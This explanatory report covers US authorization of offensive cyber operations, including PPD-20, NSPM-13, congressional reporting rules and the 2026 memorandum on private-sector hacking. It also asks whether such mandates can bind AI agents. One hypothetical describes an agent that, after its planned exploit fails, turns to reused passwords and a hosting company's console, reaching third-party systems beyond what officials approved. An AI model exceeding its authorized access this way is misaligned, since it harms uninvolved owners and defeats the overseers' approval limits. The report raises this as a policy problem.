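# Legal authorization and rules of engagement for offensive cyber operations, and whether they can bind AI agents

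## What has to be settled before a state hacks a foreign network?

In an offensive cyber operation, a state enters or interferes with computer systems in another country without their owners' consent. Intelligence services do this to collect secrets, armed forces to disable an opponent's equipment, and law enforcement agencies to disrupt criminals they cannot arrest. Governments limit their own hacking through a mandate, which is everything they tell their operators they may and may not do in one operation or campaign. The mandate's scope is the systems, actions, effects and period of time it covers.

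An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own actions and tools. Whether a mandate can also bind an AI agent depends a good deal on how much of an operation anyone can describe in advance, which is usually less than an outsider would expect.

American policy divides cyber operations into two kinds. The current public definitions come from the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum that sets up a program in which vetted private companies hack foreign criminal groups under federal control. A cyber effects operation manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys systems or data. A cyber surveillance operation covertly enters systems to collect information, including information for a later effects operation. Both begin in much the same way.

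### How an intrusion unfolds

People divide intrusions into different numbers of stages. Rob Joyce, who then ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), counted six in a talk covered in The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016). In *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack* (2015), Gary Brown of Marine Corps University lists five: identification, penetration, presence, exploitation and harm. MITRE, a US research organization that catalogs the behavior of intruders, lists fifteen goals. These accounts differ mostly in detail, and a hypothetical case is easier to follow than any of them. Suppose a government wants to disable, for one week, the server a ransomware gang uses to run its extortion business. Analysts have the server's network address.

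Planners may know a server's network address without knowing where the machine is, and one physical computer can host several virtual servers, according to the Department of Defense's *JP 3-12*, the US military's doctrine for cyberspace operations. So the gang's server may share its hardware with a dentist's appointment system, and the planners may not find this out until much later. The public can read only the 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*. A revision followed in December 2022, but only holders of department access cards can see it, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023). The sentences on gaining access that DefenseScoop quoted from the revision are close to those in the 2018 edition.

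Next the operators need a way in. Joyce said his teams watched a target network for a long time to learn who its key people were, which email accounts mattered and how far the network extended. "We'll poke and poke and wait and wait until we get in," he said. The opening might be an infected attachment, an unpatched known flaw, an employee working from home, or the point where the network connects to a heating controller. By Joyce's account, flaws unknown to the software's maker played a smaller part than outsiders tend to imagine. An official who approves an operation at this point is approving a search for a way in, since nobody yet knows which of these openings will work or whether any will. The Department of Defense warns its commanders that access is not guaranteed.

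Operators may also pass through other machines on the way. They reach the target through an access path, which is a chain of machines, accounts and flaws. Some links in the chain may be third-party infrastructure, meaning that they belong to neither the attacking state nor its adversary. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* explained in 2009 that an attacker can take over the computers of uninvolved people and use them in the operation. US doctrine calls cyberspace "blue" if the United States and its partners protect it, "red" if an adversary owns or controls it, and "gray" otherwise. Even in gray cyberspace, every physical component has an owner and is in some state's territory, and operators may not learn which owner or state until they reach it.

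The operators' first foothold often gives them few permissions, so they look for an account with more. Joyce mentioned administrators' passwords left in scripts as one of the simple lapses that let intruders in. The operators then move sideways through the network. According to CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, this often means exploring the network to find the target and passing through several systems and accounts to reach it. In the invented case, the stolen account might belong to a technician who also looks after forty other customers of the same hosting company, and the signed proposal did not mention them.

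The intended effect is the part of an operation that planners can specify most precisely, but it is also the hardest to predict. A purpose-built tool depends on assumptions about the target, from the type of operating system to the serial number of the hardware, and the Department of Defense treats every assumption that intelligence cannot confirm as added risk. Effects can also spread through links between systems that the planner did not know about. Harm to people or systems other than the target is called a collateral effect. The National Academies committee judged that small details of configuration can change the outcome of an attack, and that its indirect effects usually matter more than the direct ones.

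The operators then either leave the network or stay in it. Joyce's stages end with taking and exploiting the data, Brown's with harm, and MITRE's list with impact, and none of them includes leaving. Somebody still has to decide whether to remove the tools or keep them there for next time, and whether the server comes back after the week is over. US planners separate effects that their own side can recall or end from those it cannot, and expect the second kind to need more coordination beforehand.

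### Access and effect

The National Academies committee compared a cyberattack to breaking into a filing cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick. Access is a way to reach the cabinet, which is easier if it is in an office in Washington than on the International Space Station. The payload is what the intruder does once the drawer is open, such as destroying or altering the papers. Spying requires the same vulnerability and access, and according to the committee, it differs technically from an attack only in the payload.

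This is alarming for the victim because an intruder with an administrator's rights can either copy files or delete them. Brown concluded that spying and warfare in cyberspace can look identical until the very end. He compared access gained in advance and held in reserve to explosives planted for later use, but he thought such pre-positioning alone was neither aggression nor quite espionage.

The law nonetheless treats espionage and aggressive activity very differently. On Brown's reading, international law neither permits nor forbids espionage, and states tolerate it from one another, whereas aggressive activity may amount to a use of force, which the UN Charter prohibits. (The law of war also gives "attack" a narrower meaning than ordinary speech does.) Internal American rules made the same distinction. The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a once top-secret presidential directive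 of 2012, kept the existing procedures for collecting intelligence and put most of its new requirements on operations meant to produce effects. But any operation, including spying, needed the president's specific approval if it was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences," such as loss of life or serious economic impact.

Official documents differ on where spying ends and attack begins. The presidential texts of 2012 and 2026 sort operations by their primary purpose. Military doctrine also sorts missions by intent, but it sorts the individual actions within a mission by their effects. Under that doctrine, an action in foreign cyberspace counts as exploitation if it causes no noticeable denial of service or manipulation, even if it places tools for a later attack. Intruders often have to damage something in order to spy, for example by weakening antivirus software or forcing a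 reboot. The 2026 White House memorandum therefore counts some temporary disruption as surveillance, so an operator with permission only to spy may cause it, provided that nobody intends it to have physical effects or make the system less usable.

The purpose of an operation can also change. Brown pointed out that access gained for espionage may later prompt someone to consider using it for an attack. This seems a good reason to approve access and effect separately, even when the same team will do both. US planners already face a similar issue, because the authority they need can differ between phases of an operation.

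### The layers of permission

In the United States, permission for an operation comes down through several layers rather than from a single document, and each layer settles a different kind of question.

The Constitution and statutes determine which institutions may act, who must authorize them, and what Congress must be told. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a 2011 law affirmed that the Department of Defense may conduct offensive operations in cyberspace when the president directs it to, subject to the law of armed conflict. Another statute requires a written presidential finding for covert action but exempts traditional military activities, a category in which Congress has included clandestine military operations in cyberspace.

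In an executive directive, which ranks below the statutes, the president decides which officials may approve which operations. The 2012 White House directive required the president's approval for the gravest operations. It also required consent from countries where effects were likely or that hosted American computers used for the operation, with exceptions for some military action, for self-defense and for cases the president chose. Officials were also required to make their policy decisions broad enough to guide later proposals with the same risks. In 2018 the White House replaced the directive with a classified memorandum, NSPM-13.

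An operation order then turns policy into a task for particular forces by setting the objective and authorizing the mission. Offensive missions need their own authority because they are episodic, unlike the daily defense of military networks. Rules of engagement define when, where and how those forces may use force or other specified measures. They can, for example, confine a team to actions likely to cause little or no collateral effect. Finally, the target itself must be approved. Commanders and agencies nominate targets for a joint list, and each target has a folder that should record details such as network addresses and software configuration. A commander who has an order with relevant objectives and suitable rules of engagement may then act against a listed target.

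The state also has to deconflict the operation, which means checking with other agencies and allies that it will not harm their own operations. This matters more in cyber operations than on land, because two agencies may have access to the same foreign server, and one may be about to cut off the email that the other is secretly reading.

The upper layers concern institutions and consequences, and only the lowest concerns machines. Even there, the folder describes the target, and none of the public documents requires a complete list of the machines on the way to it. The 2012 directive came closest by requiring "all reasonable efforts" to identify the owners and locations of the targets and related infrastructure. It would be hard to require more than effort for a path that does not exist yet.

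### What a mandate can fix

Together, the layers can settle seven things. The examples below come from the three American documents, and the last column shows what may still be undecided when the official signs.

| Item | Example of a limit | What may still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Only companies that the government has vetted and accepted (White House, 2026) | Very little |
| Against what | Only foreign criminal groups that are not part of a government (White House, 2026) | Who else uses the same machine |
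| By which route | Reasonable efforts to identify owners and locations (White House, 2012) | Most of the machines in between |
| By which methods | The least intrusive feasible, for defensive operations (White House, 2012) | Which flaw or account will work |
| With what effect | Reduce a function by a stated percentage (Department of Defense) | Links to other systems |
| For how long | Stated start and stop times for a disruption (Department of Defense) | Whether the system will recover on time |
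| When to stop or ask | Stop and notify on finding that an operation has strayed onto a US system (White House, 2026) | Whether the operator will notice |

The last row has to cover what the other rows leave open. A mandate that cannot name the route or the method can still specify which discoveries end the permission. The 2026 White House memorandum requires procedures of this kind for companies that discover they have exceeded the approved limits or come to believe an approved operation may kill or seriously injure someone. Such a clause is easy to write, but it works only if the operator can recognize the situation, and the operator's screen does not show which country a machine belongs to.

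### What makes an AI agent different

States have long used software to hack, which raises the question of what an AI agent changes. Ordinary malware picks its next action by rules that somebody wrote before launch. If the machine runs a certain operating system, the program copies itself there; if it finds a certain controller, it sends a certain command. This is true even of malware that spreads to places its makers never heard of or alters its own code to escape detection. Reviewers can read and test the rules in advance, and the US military requires technical evaluations that document the conditions under which a tool should work.

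An AI agent is usually built around a large language model, which developers train on vast amounts of text instead of programming its behavior line by line. The operator gives the agent a goal in ordinary language and a set of tools, such as a command line and a network scanner. The model proposes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next command. This continues until the model treats the task as finished or something stops it. Because nobody writes the sequence of commands in advance, two runs against the same network may take different routes. A reviewer can read the instructions, restrict the tools and study earlier test runs, but can't inspect a list of all the paths the agent could take.

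The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since an engineer can confine an agent so tightly that it behaves much like a script. It is clearest when something goes wrong. Suppose the ransomware gang has patched the flaw the plan relied on. Malware built for that flaw fails, and the operation stops until a person thinks of something else. An agent with the same goal can try a reused password and then, as a human operator might, the hosting company's administration console, which would give it access to the gang's server and every other customer's. The console belongs to a third party, and the official who approved the operation did not know about it.

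## Who may approve a United States military cyber operation?

From 2012 to 2018, an American operation to disrupt or damage a foreign network usually needed the agreement of several departments, and the president decided the most serious cases. Since 2018 the president has been able to pass much of this power to the Secretary of Defense, who can then approve operations without taking each one to the White House. Power that a higher official hands down within stated conditions is called delegated authority. The document that made the change is still classified, so the public knows about it mainly from officials' remarks and news reports that cite unnamed sources.

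In the formal chain of command, orders go from the president through the Secretary of Defense to the head of Cyber Command, the military's force for hacking and for defending its own networks. The department's senior civilian for cyber policy can't order an operation. Katherine Sutton, who holds that post, explained in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (2026) that the law has her supervise policy and Cyber Command's administration but gives her no control over operational matters. The debate since 2012 has been about how far down this chain a decision may be made and whom the decision-maker has to consult.

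### The 2012 directive

Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which the White House issued in 2012, became public in June 2013, when The Guardian published a copy leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Besides intelligence collection, the directive covered two kinds of operation meant to produce effects outside the government's own networks. Those meant to stop an attack or an imminent threat were defensive, and all others were offensive. Under the directive, an American team that broke into a foreign server to halt an attack was therefore acting defensively.

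The "significant consequences" that sent an operation to the president were loss of life, significant damage to property, serious economic impact on the United States, serious harm to its foreign policy, and significant retaliation against it. Planners who know the target can roughly estimate the first three. Diplomatic harm and retaliation are harder to estimate because they depend on whether the victim notices the operation, identifies who was responsible and decides to respond. Almost any operation against another government could cause a diplomatic dispute if it became known, so a cautious department had good reason to send its proposal to the president.

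Other departments also reviewed proposed operations. A working group run from the White House considered policy questions, including the risk of retaliation, the possible loss of intelligence and whether to tell the countries where the targeted computers were. Disputes went up to committees of deputy secretaries and then of cabinet members. In *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (2022), Herb Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber policy, cites an account that the process required consensus among departments including Defense and State. One department's objection could therefore hold up another's operation, which inconvenienced the military but gave the departments a chance to keep their operations from interfering with one another.

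PPD-20 already let the Secretary of Defense act alone in emergencies. If an attack was imminent or under way and there was no time to reach the president, the secretary could order a defensive operation with limited effects. By 2017 some strategists were arguing that this kind of emergency was constant.

### Why a continuous campaign needs standing approval

*Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), by Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, argues that the United States should act continuously to keep the initiative, a doctrine now called persistent engagement. Deterrence works when an opponent who could attack does nothing for fear of the response. Fischerkeller and Harknett thought this a poor fit for computer networks, where states are always within reach of one another and can make small gains every day by stealing designs or planting tools for later. Because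 no single theft is worth a war, a government that saves its response for a grave attack may never respond at all, while its losses add up.

Cyber Command adopted the idea in its 2018 vision, *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*. It planned to "defend forward", which meant acting "as close as possible to the origin of adversary activity" and no longer waiting at the edge of American networks. It hoped constant pressure would make opponents spend more on their own defense and attack less.

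Much of this activity requires no permission to hack. In "hunt forward" missions, American teams search a partner country's networks for intruders at that country's invitation. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), the head of Cyber Command and the NSA reported more than two dozen such missions in 2025. Approval is more difficult when a team enters a network uninvited.

To be useful, an approval has to cover something that lasts longer than a list of machines. Suppose a foreign group runs an influence campaign from twenty rented servers and replaces several of them every week. If planners write a proposal that names those twenty, half will be gone by the time the last department agrees to it. An approval can instead name the opponent, the purpose, the kinds of effect, a limit on harm and an end date, and let a commander decide whether a newly found server falls within those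 terms. Cyber Command accordingly called in its vision for speed and agility in policy guidance and decision-making as well as in operations.

Under a standing approval, much of the judgment that the departments used to make together falls to someone with less rank and less time, when the new server is first seen. This seems acceptable if the terms are clear and the commander can tell when a case falls outside them. It is more worrying if the terms are loose, because nobody higher up will review the individual case until afterwards.

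The doctrine's relation to deterrence remains unclear. Cyber Command promised in its vision that persistent action would help deter aggression, though Fischerkeller and Harknett had presented persistence as the alternative to deterrence. Writing in RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), Erica Lonergan, a scholar of cyber conflict, still finds this ambiguity in American strategy. Some of the language implies that operations should change an opponent's behavior, and some that they should simply gain an advantage. The difference matters to whoever approves an operation, because one meant as a signal involves a political decision about what to signal and to whom, while one meant to break a hacking group's tools can be judged more or less on its results.

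### What Congress authorized

In August 2018 Congress gave the new approach a firmer legal basis in the defense act for fiscal year 2019. In a letter printed in WisPolitics' *Cyberspace solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture* (2022), Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher wrote that they had drafted and supported the law, and that Congress wanted the country to be "more agile and forward" in offensive operations.

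Section 1632 of the act amended what is now section 394 of Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces. Under section 394, the Secretary of Defense prepares for military cyber operations, including clandestine ones, and conducts them "when appropriately authorized". Congress affirmed that such operations may take place short of hostilities or where no hostilities are occurring, for example to prepare for later action. Section 394 does not specify who must authorize each operation, so that decision was left to the president.

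Section 1642 of the act names Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. If any of them is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" against the United States in cyberspace, the National Command Authority (the president and the Secretary of Defense) may have Cyber Command take proportional action in foreign networks to disrupt it. This comes close to describing a standing campaign in statute.

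Section 1632 also settled an old dispute over whether secret military hacking counts as covert action. American law defines covert action as activity meant to influence conditions abroad while keeping the government's role hidden. The president must make a finding for such action and report it to the intelligence committees of Congress. Traditional military activities are exempt, but the exemption was hard to apply to hacking. Congress had explained in 1991 that it meant operations under a military commander that were connected to ongoing or expected hostilities and in which the overall American role would be acknowledged. A secret peacetime intrusion fit this description poorly, because attackers rarely acknowledge their role.

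The 2018 act brought clandestine military operations in cyberspace under the exemption if the president or the secretary authorizes them and they serve one of several listed purposes, such as defending against malicious cyber activity. The CIA generally needs a finding to disable a foreign server and hide the American role, whereas Cyber Command can do the same thing with the same code on the secretary's authority and report to the armed services committees instead.

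In exchange, Congress asked for information. The main duties come from sections 395 and 396 of Title 10 and from the defense act for fiscal year 2020:

| Event | What the Department of Defense must send to Congress | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The president delegates authority over cyber operations to the secretary | A description of the authority | 15 days |
| The secretary approves a concept of operations under that authority | Notice of the approval, with its objectives | 15 days |
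| The military conducts a "sensitive" cyber operation | Written notice | 48 hours |
| The military uses a cyber capability as a weapon | Written notice | 48 hours |
| A calendar year ends | A summary of all named cyber operations | March 1 |

The 48-hour deadline for notifying Congress runs from the operation, so Congress learns of it after it is over. The deadline applies only to sensitive operations. Under the definition as amended in 2019, an operation is sensitive if it targets a terrorist organization or a country with which the United States is not in acknowledged hostilities, and the military rates at least one risk, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection, as medium or high. The military makes these ratings itself before the operation, so an underestimate can both mislead the approving commander and keep Congress from getting prompt notice.

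### What is known about NSPM-13

Donald Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) in the same month as the defense act. The fullest official description is one sentence from the Pentagon's general counsel, which the trade publication MeriTalk quoted in 2020: the memorandum "allows for the delegation of well-defined authorities to the Secretary of Defense" for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. NSPM-11 on military AI is the later document, issued in June 2026, because the numbering restarted in Trump's second term.

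Lin adds that, according to a member of the Joint Staff, whoever receives the delegated authority can make coordination and approval decisions that would otherwise belong to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. The Pentagon can so run the consultation with other departments itself and decide what to do about their objections. But the Joint Staff official also said that "some things are always going to stay at the presidential level", and that this division of authority reflected a discussion of risk among the most senior officials.

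The upper limit is less certain. The Washington Post reported in September 2018, from unnamed sources, that the military could act without a lengthy approval process if an operation fell short of a use of force and would not cause death, destruction or significant economic impact. If this is right, the upper limit looks much like the old test of significant consequences, and the main change was to how operations below it are reviewed. The officials' phrases fit this reading but do not prove it. "Well-defined" could refer to named opponents, particular missions, kinds of effect or all of these, and "time-sensitive" could mean anything from minutes to an election season.

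Congress also had trouble getting the memorandum. In February 2019, leaders from both parties on the House Armed Services Committee and one of its subcommittees wrote to the president asking for it. After months without an answer, lawmakers demanded it in the next defense act, which Trump signed that December. Representative Jim Langevin, who signed the letter, said the administration took more than 17 months to hand over the documents Congress needed for oversight.

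MeriTalk reported that Langevin was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place" after reading the memorandum. That assessment carries some weight because Langevin had seen the text and had signed the letter demanding it, but the value of the checks depends on how they are used. Langevin also asked for measures of success beyond the number of operations conducted, which suggests that Congress could count the operations more easily than it could judge their success.

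### Operations from 2018 to 2020

The first well-known operation after the change came during the November 2018 midterm elections. The Washington Post reported that Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media. Trump confirmed the operation in a 2020 interview. The aim was to keep the company from causing trouble around election day, so a decision made a week later would have been too late.

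Two reports from June 2019 show how much the president's involvement could vary. The Washington Post reported that Trump approved a cyberattack on computers that controlled Iranian missile launches after Iran shot down an American drone. The New York Times reported that the United States had been placing potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid, and that two officials believed Trump had not been briefed on it in any detail. Trump denied the story. If it was accurate, the president personally approved a strike in a crisis, while officials below him approved a slower, quieter operation with potentially far worse consequences. A test based on immediate effects could produce this result, because planted code does nothing visible until someone uses it.

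In the fall of 2020, according to The Washington Post, Cyber Command attacked TrickBot, a network of more than a million infected computers that criminals rented out. Officials feared the network might disrupt the election. The infected machines received a false update that directed them to contact themselves instead of the criminals' servers, which temporarily cut them off from their controllers. The machines were third-party infrastructure belonging to the criminals' victims in many countries, and nobody could have asked all the owners for permission or even listed them beforehand.

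King and Gallagher wrote in the letter published by WisPolitics that the new policies were "reportedly used with great effect" against Russian information operations in 2018 and 2020. The public evidence shows only that the operations took place and that at least two of them temporarily disrupted their targets. TrickBot's operators recovered much of their network, and nobody outside the government can say what the Internet Research Agency would have achieved on election day with its connection intact.

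### Escalation and other people's networks

Critics of persistent engagement worried first that opponents would retaliate. Jason Healey of Columbia University argued in *The Implications of Persistent (and Permanent) Engagement in Cyberspace* (2019) that the doctrine could cause escalation. An opponent whose networks are under constant attack may see forward defense as aggression and hit back harder, and American commanders may then read the response as proof that they need to press harder still. Healey didn't treat this outcome as certain, but objected that the doctrine's supporters assumed the pressure would calm things down and had no plan for noticing if it caused escalation instead.

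Fischerkeller and Harknett replied that states have tacitly agreed to compete in networks below the level of armed conflict, and that continuous contact teaches each side where the limits are. They call this agreed competition. Lin reports that Jacquelyn Schneider, a colleague at the Hoover Institution, also plays down the risk of escalation and sees norms against it taking hold. Lin disagrees with much of this. By 2026, though, Lonergan saw a growing consensus that the United States should worry less about escalation.

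The record since 2018 somewhat supports the optimists, because no publicly known cyber operation of this kind has led to a war. But the sample is small and skewed. It includes only disclosed operations, and the most dangerous proposals presumably went to the president or never went ahead. A low rate of escalation under those limits doesn't show that they were unnecessary.

Allies pose a more practical problem. Hackers who work for Russia or Iran rent servers in Germany or the Netherlands, so defending forward often means acting on an ally's territory. Before Operation Glowing Symphony, the 2016 campaign against Islamic State media, American officials quarreled over which host countries to tell. Max Smeets, a researcher on cyber conflict, warned in work published in 2019 and 2020 that such operations could disrupt allied intelligence collection and damage trust. Opponents might even route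 their traffic through particular countries to cause friction between those countries and Washington.

Notifying an ally first takes time and adds to the number of people who might give the operation away, and some hosts will say no. Smeets suggested that allies agree in advance on when each may operate in the other's networks. Such an agreement would work like a standing approval inside the Pentagon and share its weakness, because the parties have to foresee the kinds of cases that will arise. CFR's *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*, a critique of the 2026 strategy, argues that expanded offensive operations will require more allied help with access, coordination and deconfliction.

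The Biden administration's 2022 review also centered on allied networks. According to the Washington Post story that Lin discusses, the Pentagon had been able to override a State Department objection without giving a reason or telling the White House. Under the change, it would have to keep the White House and the State Department informed of Cyber Command's reasons for going ahead. The State Department would also reportedly gain more say in whether to notify third countries. King and Gallagher had urged Biden to leave the process alone, arguing that any sign of weakening would make American threats less credible. Gallagher separately objected to extra interagency input "in the midst of the execution phase", when a delay can cause the team to lose its access.

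A duty to explain is much weaker than a veto, and that November CyberScoop reported that Biden was set to leave most of the Pentagon's authority in place. But the duty gave the State Department a second chance to take an objection to the White House before the operation. This seems a sensible compromise for operations that cross allied territory, provided the explanation comes early enough for someone to act on it.

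Lin thought the debate was badly framed and wanted a clear list of the few cyber operations that must go to the president. Only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, because their use could lead to a much wider war and involves trade-offs for the whole country. Most cyber operations are nothing like this, and some have effects that nobody would notice, so sending them all to the president makes little sense. Lin's list would include any operation reasonably likely to affect an adversary's nuclear command and control. The Pentagon could still approve operations against space systems unless they affected nuclear command and control.

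The example also shows that such a list is hard to apply. Some satellites carry both ordinary military traffic and nuclear orders, and an operator inside a ground station may not know which kind the system handles. A rule about what an operation "could reasonably be expected to affect" helps only if someone has assessed the likely effects beforehand, with decent intelligence.

### Venezuela, Iran and the 2026 strategies

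American officials said little about particular cyber operations for years, but in 2026 they began to publicize them. Rudd told the Senate that Cyber Command had integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" into Operation Absolute Resolve, the mission in Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. Sutton called the mission the best example of combining cyber operations with other kinds of force. Neither described the effects or the systems involved.

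Official accounts of the US cyber role in Iran do not quite match. *The Trump Administration Has a Cyber Strategy. Does It Have a Plan?* (Just Security, 2026) reports that the preamble to the White House's new strategy refers to offensive cyber operations there. Rudd's statement mentioned helping Israel and other partners with cyber defense and giving policymakers information and options. Both accounts may well be true, since commanders seldom volunteer details during a war.

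Approval works differently for cyber operations that support a raid or an air campaign than it did for the campaigns of 2018 to 2020. The president has normally approved the larger operation, and the cyber part can go through the same military plan. That makes it easier to say who is responsible, but the cyber part may get less separate scrutiny, because the planners of a raid will judge a blackout mainly by whether it protects the aircraft.

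The White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* on March 6, 2026. In its five pages of text, the administration warns adversaries that American cyber capabilities "can be swiftly and effectively deployed". Just Security points out that the strategy assigns no role to any department and omits the commitment to international law and norms that had long been central to American cyber diplomacy. Lonergan, in the RUSI collection, sees more continuity than change in its offensive stance, since the Biden administration had kept both persistent engagement and defend forward. On this view, the main novelty is the hint of a role for private companies. The administration followed the strategy in August with a memorandum on hacking by companies. Its approval process resembles that of NSPM-13 in many respects, according to the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential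 Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*.

Rudd told senators that the March strategy "affords additional operational latitude". It is hard to see how from the public text, which gives no department a task and so can hardly change which official may approve an operation. The latitude may come from the implementation plan, much of which is classified, according to CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*. Or Rudd may have meant that the White House now wants more operations and will approve them more often. That would be a real change for Cyber Command even if every rule on approval stayed the same. The administration has also widened the list of possible opponents. Its May 2026 counterterrorism strategy includes offensive cyber operations among the responses to groups it considers a threat, as Nextgov/FCW's *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy*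 (2026) reported.

The rules may be changing. *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) cites four people familiar with the plans, who said in December 2025 that the administration would re-examine NSPM-13 as part of carrying out the new strategy. One person described an intent to "take off the kid gloves" within agencies that already have legal authority to hack. The sources cautioned that the plans could change. No revised text appears to have become public by early December 2026, but that is weak evidence that the policy is unchanged, because presidents need not publish such directives and often classify them, as the privacy group EPIC explains in *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*.

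The Pentagon's own cyber strategy, its first since 2023, also seems not to be public yet. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* reported in September 2026 that release was days away, though two of its three sources warned that the date might slip. The strategy is expected to make cyber operations a routine part of military planning and give regional commanders more options to use them. A defense contractor's job advertisement mentioned an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort, but did not describe them.

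The White House strategy calls for AI agents to help "securely scale network defense and disruption", but Just Security observes that the strategy does not address the safeguards offensive agents would need. Rudd reports a growing number of AI pilot projects at Cyber Command, many of which affect current operations. Sutton wants AI to take over activities "in lower risk areas" so that human operators can concentrate on specialized work. Under delegated authority, officials already sort operations by risk to decide who may approve them. An agent that chooses its own path through a network can move from a low-risk area to a high-risk one within a single task, so the approval would have to specify what happens in that case.

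## What does a published mandate for offensive hacking say?

The public knows most hacking mandates only through leaks, as with PPD-20, or officials' remarks, as with NSPM-13. But the White House published the memorandum that Donald Trump signed on August 12, 2026, except for a classified annex. It is only a few pages long, so a reader can consider what a company would have to know or predict to obey each clause.

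The administration justifies the program mainly by the scale of cyber-enabled crime. American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to it in 2025, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Officials hope companies can add speed and capacity. But as recently as March, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross denied that the plan was for companies to engage "in a cyber offensive campaign", CyberScoop reported.

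### Approving the package

Two executive directors oversee the program, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security. They must review every "cyber operations package" and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. A company can obey this rule by checking that it has the document, but it is less clear what the document permits, because the White House left a package's contents to standard templates that the directors still had to write. In *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, the lawyers Cooper and Chertoff (2026) expect a package to be a proposal that identifies targets and procedures.

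The level of detail in a package affects which systems an operator can claim authority to access. A package that names only the ransomware gang's server from the earlier example plainly excludes the hosting company's administration console, but if it names "the infrastructure supporting the gang", an operator could argue that the console is included.

A template can also require a company to state who else uses a server, but the company may not know. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* asks how confident officials must be that they have identified a target correctly, how they will treat unknown locations and actors, and what they will do when legitimate customers share the infrastructure. If the form let the company answer "unknown", the directors would at least see the uncertainty they were accepting.

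The memorandum doesn't make clear who would do the hacking. It describes a program that authorizes companies to conduct operations, but it gives the directors power to approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments". In *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown says this wording may mean that officials will carry out the operations, with companies proposing targets and supplying tools.

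Companies that carry out operations themselves have good reason to want detailed instructions. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said on a panel covered in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) that companies are protected only if they follow the government's directions and use no discretion of their own. In a March alert reprinted as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*, WilmerHale's lawyers had similarly advised contractors to get explicit instructions for every aspect of an operation.

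Such instructions take time to write and check. Nick Leiserson, another panel member, thought the program could offer speed or deconfliction but not both. Companies with more leeway would move faster but would be more likely to disrupt a Justice Department investigation just before an indictment.

### Deciding who is a criminal

A company may target only a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans, their government or American interests. The group must not be "an institutional part of a foreign government" or wholly operated under a government's direction. Investigators can often establish that a group is stealing money, but finding out who is behind it is harder. On that question, the White House presumes that a group is independent of any state unless "clear intelligence" establishes a connection.

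The presumption makes the clause much easier to obey, since a company that knows nothing about a gang's backers may still propose an operation against the gang. But it also gives the company little reason to find out. Government agencies probably hold any clear intelligence. Jason Kikta, also on the panel, called it "farcical" to suppose that companies would be better than the NSA at identifying who is behind an attack.

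In CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, Nikita Shah and Emily Harding support the program but think this part needs work. They point out that some criminal groups receive money from a state, some take orders from one, and others are coerced into cooperating. Telling these apart can take months, and by then the chance to act may have passed. They recommend that the government draw up a list of permitted targets and share the intelligence behind it with companies. A company would then only need to know whether a group was on the list.

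The memorandum forbids operations against groups "wholly operated" by a state, a narrower category than the state-associated groups Shah and Harding describe. A gang that does occasional jobs for Russian intelligence but otherwise steals for itself is not wholly operated by the state, so it remains a legitimate target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reads the memorandum's definition the same way.

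There is a reasonable case for the presumption. Governments use criminals as proxies partly because the link is hard to prove, and Cooper and Chertoff suggest that the administration may want to disrupt these proxies. If suspicion of state ties were enough to protect a gang, many of the worst gangs would be safe. But an American presumption doesn't bind Russian officials. If they regard a group as theirs, they may treat an attack on it as an attack on Russia, whatever the company was entitled to assume.

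Bailey also noted that the memorandum mentions fraud and cybercrime without clearly limiting which crimes count. When asked whether companies could spy on foreign groups that try to influence American politics, he could not rule it out, though he hoped existing law would forbid it.

### Predicting the worst outcomes

The directors may not approve an operation that results in "Critical Outcomes". This covers any operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. To apply the ban, officials have to predict an operation's physical consequences, which may spread through systems nobody has mapped, and then predict how international law would classify them.

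This definition is narrower than PPD-20's test of significant consequences, and it leaves out economic harm. An operation that cut off a cloud provider's customers for a day and cost them millions could therefore stay below the threshold. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that the memorandum gives no guidance on how officials should assess such harms, including lost data and failures that spread through shared cloud services. Cooper and Chertoff add that the memorandum doesn't specify whether a more senior official could approve an operation above the threshold or nobody could.

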